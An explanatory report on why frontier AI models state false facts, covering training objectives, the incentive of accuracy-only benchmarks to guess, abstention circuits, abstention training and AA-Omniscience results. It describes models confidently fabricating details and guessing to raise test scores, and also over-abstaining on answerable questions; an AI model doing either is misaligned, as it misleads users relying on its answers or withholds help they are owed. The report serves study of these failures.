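# Basic factual errors by frontier AI models, from wrong airport gates to invented clinical scores

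## What a basic factual error is

A basic factual error by an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a wrong statement about a plain fact that a person could check by reading, for example, a departures board or a patient's chart. In one hypothetical case, a traveller asks a chatbot which gate her flight leaves from, and it answers B22 when the board shows B41. In another, a doctor uses an AI scribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, and the draft gives the patient a score of 14 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire that nobody went through during the consultation. Both answers look normal because they have the right form, so a reader can find the error only by checking the board or the recording.

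Both examples resemble real cases. In *The wrong terminal*, the blogger 0x4d44 describes walking to the wrong security checkpoint at Montreal airport on ChatGPT's advice. *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023) includes a note in which a pre-release version of GPT-4 gave a patient's body-mass index as 14.8, although nobody had stated her weight.

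ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models, and they also make basic factual errors, partly because of how they generate text.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3,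 an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Popular accounts often explain chatbot mistakes only by how chatbots produce text. Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel*, for instance, says that chatbots string together the words most likely to come next. Kalai and colleagues think this doesn't explain much, since people also speak one word at a time. They look instead at where the word probabilities come from.

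The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually occurs there. The standard yardstick is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

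where $x$ is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms, a text that the model rated at one in two costs 0.69, and one that it rated at one in a thousand costs 6.9. Training pushes the average cost down. Nothing in the formula refers to truth: a true sentence earns its probability by recurring in the training text or by resembling what does, and a false sentence can earn it in the same way. Kalai and colleagues show that even a corpus without a single error would leave a model fitted in this manner producing some false statements.

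Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give replies that people or other models rate highly. Post-training often aims to reduce falsehoods, and it does make models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it has other goals too. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and AI company co-founder, lists speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, and calls the resulting systems "plausibility engines".

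After training, a model's parameters don't change until the developer updates them. The model can use newer or private information only if it is in the context, which consists of the user's words and any documents, audio transcripts or search results the software adds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls a model that works from its parameters alone "parametric" and one that can query outside sources "tool-augmented". Retrieval means fetching outside material for the model to read before it answers.

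This division applies to both opening examples. An airport assigns today's gate long after training has ended, so a model can learn it only from the context. The same is true of whatever a patient said this morning. Sometimes neither training nor the context contains the fact. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which received the audio or the transcript but no patient record. When a patient's name was inaudible, training could not have supplied it, but some of the notes still contained a name.

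### The kinds of error

A *factual error* is a false statement, whatever its cause. KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026) describes an example from a flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that was diverted by a thunderstorm. Gemini told a passenger that the airport had no ground stop (an order holding flights), but the Federal Aviation Administration's site showed all traffic halted.

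*Unfaithful output* is text that contradicts the document or recording the model received, or is not supported by it. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of about 7.7 per cent, but the note had 7.0.

A model's output can be faithful to its source and still be false. In 2024 Google's AI summary gave a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. The programmer Simon Willison traced the claim to a fan site for imaginary sequels, which the model had summarised quite accurately. An output can also be true but unfaithful, as when an AI scribe correctly records a patient's sex though nothing in the recording establishes it.

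A *fabrication* is a specific detail that the model supplies without a source. One AI scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand that nobody in the consultation had mentioned. Most fabrications are also factual errors, though one may be correct by chance.

An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source that is missing from the output, and it can occur even when every sentence in the output is true. Fox and colleagues describe a consultation in which the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note recorded a prescription but not the patient's allergy status.

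*Abstention* means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing the answer. "I don't know" would have been a good reply to the birthday question, and the question invited it.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard analogy of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives rain a 70 per cent chance. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training can make them less so. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which attached 60 per cent confidence to every answer, and was right 60 per cent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which answers to trust. It would lack discrimination, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and ordinary discrimination.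 To bring its errors down to 5 per cent by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers.

### The trouble with "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls most of these errors hallucinations, a word with no settled meaning. The older technical usage comes from research on automatic summaries. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) recounts that this research separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. Under this usage, an added detail counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Yona and colleagues instead use "extrinsic hallucinations" to mean statements that are wrong about the real world. They propose narrowing the word further, to errors delivered without appropriate qualification, so a chatbot that wrongly answered "possibly B22, but check the board" would be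 mistaken but not hallucinating.

Theorists have defined hallucination more broadly. In the formal framework that *Innovation* (2026) adopts, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements that are absent from Wikipedia, many of which are true. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a hospital trial of scribe software, used a broad everyday definition of hallucination as text that is incorrect, misleading or fabricated but seems true. Under that definition, 47 per cent of the staff who answered its survey reported hallucinations. That figure is the share of people who noticed at least one problem, and it counts drug allergies that were never discussed together with irrelevant remarks about living arrangements, so it cannot be compared with a rate of false answers to quiz questions.

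In September 2025, Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to check claims online, called "hallucination" a "nearly worthless" term, in a passage that Willison quotes with approval. Caulfield complained that a word for things made up out of nothing had spread to any error or imperfect summary. Willison himself had used it for the *Encanto 2* case, but conceded after some pushback that the model had done its job and that the fault lay in the wider search system. The distinction matters in practice because a better source would have prevented that error but would not help a model that ignores its sources. The rest of this report uses "hallucination" only where a source's own usage matters, and otherwise uses the narrower terms above.

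### Why strong models still miss simple facts

Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a question that can be answered from the word itself. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and the model probably got it wrong because it receives the word as tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

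Kalai and colleagues also asked R1 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard, in 2005. The title was wrong, and the dissertation dates from 2001. Reasoning step by step doesn't help here, because the title of a thesis can't be worked out from its author's name. They call such items arbitrary facts because nothing else in the data implies them, and the right answer to each question might as well have been chosen at random. A birthday is another example, with 364 wrong candidates and one right one.

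An airport gate number is arbitrary and changes depending on which stands are free and which aircraft are late. The traveller's question contains none of this information, so a model has to know the gate or look it up. A mathematics problem, by contrast, states its premises, and a solver can test each step against them. Skill at mathematics is therefore very weak evidence that a model will give the right gate. A PHQ-9 score, like a gate number, depends on information the model may not have. Adding up the nine answers is trivial, but a model can't calculate the score without them.

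Some airport mistakes are errors of reasoning rather than basic factual errors. In the Montreal case, the traveller already knew the gate, C73, and wanted to know which checkpoint to use. Claude mentioned that some gates there serve both United States and other international flights, but did not apply this and chose the wrong checkpoint. Reasoning helps when a model already has the relevant facts, and 0x4d44 reports that OpenAI's slower reasoning model o3 got the answer right after three minutes.

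The current generation of chatbots has, from the start, done well on hard tasks while getting plain facts wrong. Lee and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered more than 90 per cent of questions from the United States medical licensing examination correctly, in the same article that described the invented body-mass index. When the clinician then supplied the missing weight, 87 pounds at a height of 5 feet 5 inches, GPT-4 rewrote the note and presented 14.8 as the result of those measurements, which actually give 14.5. According to the article, the version that OpenAI released in March 2023 no longer put the unsupported figure in the note. A single example from a pre-release model would prove little by itself.

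Much stronger models show the same split in 2026. Fox and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to look for errors in 565 scribe notes and then, alongside an OpenAI model, to try to refute each candidate. This demanding work requires comparing a long transcript with a long note line by line. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. (Both clinicians also accepted every rejected candidate mixed into their samples, so they may have been inclined to agree.) In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, Claude Opus 5 was the most prone of four models to fill in entries it had no basis for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged 2.95 fabricated entries per run and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.06. Among the medication entries, most fabrications by all four models were in the field for the drug's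 generic name, the one item that the prescription never includes. A model can't derive the generic name from the brand name, so it has to recall it.

The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they are consistent with the distinction. Claude Opus 5 could compare the two texts when both were in its context, but when the fact wasn't in the context, success depended on whether the model had learned that particular pairing.

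More reasoning can come with more false statements. By OpenAI's own figures, which Willison reproduced in April 2025, o3 was more accurate than the earlier o1 on a set of questions about people (59 per cent against 47), but it also had a higher hallucination rate (33 per cent against 16). OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed further research.

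Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on simple factual questions has come from storing more facts in models' parameters, and much less from improving models' ability to distinguish facts they have stored reliably from those they haven't. If so, larger models will keep improving on well-documented subjects but still fail on thinly documented ones, such as the paper's example of which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. Search tools give a model access to more facts, but a model that cannot detect when its memory is unreliable has no good way to decide when to search.

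## Why a model guesses when it does not know

A model with no reliable memory of a fact can say that it doesn't know, but it often guesses instead. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and any of them could have admitted not knowing or asked where the letters came from.

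The group, most of whose members worked at OpenAI, first set out its two-step explanation for such guesses in a 2025 preprint. After pretraining, a model states falsehoods about facts it has not learned. Developers then try to train the model to stop doing this, but they judge it by tests on which guessing raises the score.

### Errors that come from pretraining

The first step compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect ruled out all the invalid ones. A model that would do badly at judging must therefore also do badly at writing, and Kalai and colleagues prove by how much.

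Take all the plausible texts that a model might write and divide them into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, where an error contains at least one falsehood. Assume that the training text contains no errors. This is generous, since real corpora contain plenty. Now set the model a test. Half of the items are valid texts, in proportion to their frequency in training, and the other half are random errors. The model labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise labels it an error. The theorem is

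$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates a text, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it mislabels ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid texts and errors, so their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above this threshold and the share of training text that does.

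The proof covers two ways of failing the test. A model can label an error as valid, but only if it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The test presents the same error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test presents it. A model can also label valid texts as errors, because it gives them too little probability. If it is calibrated, its output falls below the threshold about as often as training text does. There are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they can't account for much of that low-probability output and the rest must be errors.

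One example is the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them as errors. It classifies the false dates correctly but not the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is consistent with a model that picks dates at random being wrong 364 times in 365.

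The bound doesn't rule out models that make no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that only recites error-free training text. But these models have a large $\delta$, and pretraining tends to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the cross-entropy loss. A training method that minimises this loss therefore tends towards calibration, and a calibrated model has to make errors on facts it can't learn.

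Nobody can list the facts that are missing from a training corpus, but it is possible to estimate how many there are by counting the facts that occur exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species new to her is then about 20 per cent. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

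$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $W$ is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays comes to 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that it saw once. They matter because their number indicates how many other birthdays it never saw.

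Country capitals appear constantly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. According to Kalai and colleagues, later empirical work largely supports the relation between such singletons, calibration and false statements.

Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are mentioned in many places and so should have a low singleton rate. One proposed explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for only one kind of error, and a model can do much worse.

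### Why binary grading never rewards abstention

Still, a finished chatbot does not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator would never state a falsehood if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, errors are inevitable only for base models, and post-training could in principle teach an assistant to decline to answer when it does not know. In the second step of their argument, they address why this has not fully happened.

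Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Even a guess at the stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guessed the birthdays of 10,000 strangers would get about 27 right and more than 9,900 wrong, yet it would outscore a model that abstained every time.

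Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and left 2.6 per cent unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and left 63.2 per cent unanswered. By accuracy alone o4-mini is the better model, though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had been losing points by declining to guess. When the models were told to guess and that only correct answers counted, it came out slightly ahead, with 21.8 per cent correct against 20.2 for o4-mini.

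Most influential tests use this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A fair reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets only 3 or 4, as an honest "I don't know" probably would.

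There is weaker evidence that these tests shape the models themselves. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for the scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods, so they are less likely to adopt a technique that reduces false statements but lowers accuracy somewhat. That is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues are well placed to know, but their argument rests on incentives. They haven't trained two models under different grading schemes and compared the results.

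### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. Choose a confidence threshold $t$, and score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Answering is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right can then expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 from answering, and does better to abstain. Under binary grading the same answer is worth 0.6.

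| Confidence threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that questions in AI tests should state the penalty, as an exam paper does, and that the mainstream tests should adopt it, because separate tests for hallucination get little attention. When a test does not state its penalty, a model cannot adjust its caution to match, and no single level of caution suits every scoring rule.

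An experiment in February 2026 tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the questions stated no penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

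In the same experiment, all four models abstained more often when the questions stated a higher penalty, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if it had declined all 4,326 questions.

### The choice inside the model

Incentives can explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not how a particular model comes to answer one question and decline another. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced part of this process in one of the company's Claude models. They reported a default "cannot answer" response that stays on for questions about unknown people but is switched off by familiar names, such as those of celebrities. The model can therefore guess when it recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact, because recognising the name is enough to switch off the default. *The Commit-Abstain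 Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites misfires in circuits that recognise names and other entities as an established source of hallucinations.

In their own study, they examined why a model answers even when its internal state carries signs that it shouldn't. They tested ten openly available models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three types of unanswerable questions: open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with one of the supporting documents removed.

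For the first token of the model's reply, Nguyen and colleagues took the score of the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and subtracted that of the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention, such as the opening of "Unsure". A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched whether it answered or abstained in 97.6 per cent of cases. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81 per cent of the time. Yet it stayed positive for many unanswerable questions, from 11 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

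Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. These components add their output to a running total from which the model computes its token scores. To find the components that matter for the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and in a separate run towards shut, and noted which ones resisted the push. The components with resistant gates make up the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5 per cent of all components. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse what has built up in the running total by then.

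As expected, strengthening the late components reduced false commitments (answers to unanswerable questions), but it increased false abstentions (refusals to answer questions that do have an answer) by almost as much. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' output by up to three, false commitments fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, while false abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. False commitments remained well above zero even when the researchers multiplied the output by a thousand.

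The researchers got better results from the circuit by training a small classifier to read each component's contribution separately and decide whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins, and it cut false abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The models evidently contain more information about whether a question is answerable than they use, and some of it is lost when the contributions are added together.

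The labels "answering" and "abstaining" components can mislead. When the model lost the components that favour answering, it answered more often, with 31.7 per cent of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent flipping the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also sustain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The study covers questions without an available answer, and leaves out wrong answers to questions that have one. A gate question put to a model without live data resembles the first kind, but a question about Kalai's birthday belongs to the second. The classifier also worked on two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but none of the twelve models was a frontier model.

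### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also penalize wrong answers during training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with two small models and multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, adding "I don't know" to the four options. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention a reward $r$ that they varied. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when $p - (1-p)$ exceeds $r$, so the break-even confidence is $(1+r)/2$. The results for Qwen-3-4B, the larger of the two models, were as follows.

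| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, the model never abstained, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time. At a reward of 0.3, it left two questions in five unanswered. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 71 to 82 per cent, but wrong and correct answers each fell by 17 points.

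Jha and colleagues say that rewards between −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without severe loss of accuracy. But in their table, Qwen made more errors at −0.25 than before training, and hardly fewer at 0. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, was far more sensitive. At a reward of 0.3 it abstained on every question. Before training it had been right less than half the time, well short of the 65 per cent needed to make answering worthwhile. A model that falls short of that threshold and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets the most reward by never answering. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had abstained only 0.03 per cent of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward and the rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues addressed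 this by first training the model on examples in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". After that, with a reward of −0.5, its wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent, its correct answers fell from 46 to 35 per cent, and it left 39 per cent of problems unanswered.

A second approach checks answers against documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected web pages for each training question. During training, a second model compared the whole reply with the most relevant passages. The reply earned 1 if it contradicted nothing in them, and 0 if it contradicted anything. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1, while an answer is worth at most about $p$. This reverses the incentive under binary grading, and on its own it would favour a model that never answers. Two safeguards prevent this. The training objective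 also penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, and training stops if any test of general ability falls by more than 10 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found larger gains than the medical study did. When they told Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, training cut its wrong answers to short factual questions from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent. They report that accuracy stayed mostly the same, so most of that 33-point drop must come from questions the model now declines to answer. In longer texts, such as biographies, the proportion of false claims fell by 39 per cent while the number of true ones stayed nearly the same. Scores on general tests barely changed. A rival method, which gave partial credit based on the share of claims that were verified, also reduced false claims but made the model's ordinary replies worse.

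The checking model flags only contradictions, however, so an invented detail passes if no retrieved page mentions the subject. Chen and colleagues also discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents. This kind of training therefore helps least with the facts a model is most likely to get wrong, such as those that appear in a single obituary.

### Would different grading be enough?

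Some theorists think no remedy can be complete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. One proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, and defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. Another uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no to this question for every program will be wrong infinitely often.

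Neither proof allows for abstention. The first would count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second permits only yes or no. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain, although they agree that no model will ever answer everything correctly. The two positions are compatible, since the proofs show that a model can't answer every question and always be right. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list tests that reward confident fabrication among the causes of hallucination.

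A more practical difficulty is that grading can reward a model for abstaining in the right places but can't give it the ability to find them. Four models scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty. The same problem can make a model abstain too much, as Granite did. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an ordinary ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones had to withhold half its correct answers to become reliable. The results from the commit-abstain circuit are more hopeful, since they suggest that small models, at least, have some unused information about which questions to decline. It is unknown whether that holds for a frontier model that misremembers a date.

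Kalai and colleagues note that letting a model search documents does not remove the incentive to guess, because binary grading still favours a guess when the search finds no answer. They also concede that tests with a stated penalty are somewhat artificial, since people rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions. A model could learn to respect thresholds in tests and still guess everywhere else. Their three categories (correct, wrong, abstained) also don't account for usefully hedged answers.

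OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they can't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, because the harm depends on the user. A wrong gate does no harm to someone standing under the departures board, but someone choosing between two terminals may miss a flight because of it. Any single threshold for answering will therefore be too cautious for some users and too lax for others. The training studies give little guidance on where to set it. Jha and colleagues scored their models against an answer key, and Chen and colleagues used automatic judges to rate the quality of replies, so neither study can show whether people would keep using an assistant that declined two questions in five or switch to one that guessed.

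## How often the strongest models state false facts

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave 36 models 6,000 expert-level factual questions to answer from memory, and only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026, the most accurate model was answering 67 per cent of the same questions correctly and about 24 per cent wrongly. The test, AA-Omniscience, counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Error rates in other settings can be far lower or higher.

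### How AA-Omniscience works

The questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications and rewrote or removed ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Each has a single short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. One answer is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8), and another is the county that contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The company also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

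The models answer without documents or search. The prompt instructs them to say when they don't know, because that is better than answering incorrectly, but it doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grading is strict about version numbers. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a programming library, "1.5" counts as incorrect, so some of the recorded errors are incomplete answers rather than false ones.

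Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so a guess is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of being right. The test's hallucination rate is

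$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, but not how often it lacks the answer.

GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which were 61 per cent of the total. About 49 per cent of all its replies were therefore wrong (81 per cent of 61), and the other 12 per cent were abstentions or partially correct answers. Its index was about 39 − 49 = −10. Treating 81 per cent as the share of all its answers that were false would overstate its errors by more than half. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, which reported a rate of 91 per cent for that model, correctly applied the figure to questions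 that the model couldn't answer.

Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate than GPT-5, at 36 per cent, but only about 31 per cent of its replies were wrong. That gave it the highest score on the index, 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the index, though no model they tested declined more than 58 per cent of the questions.

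### The figures since launch

The highest index score rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 13 by late November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' April 2026 ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led the September *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. All these results are on the original set of 6,000 questions.

In October 2026 the company replaced that set with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking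 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The company publishes accuracy, hallucination rate and index, and any two of them determine the third. The shares of wrong answers and some of the other values in the table are calculated from these figures, so they are approximate.

| Date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
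|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
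| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

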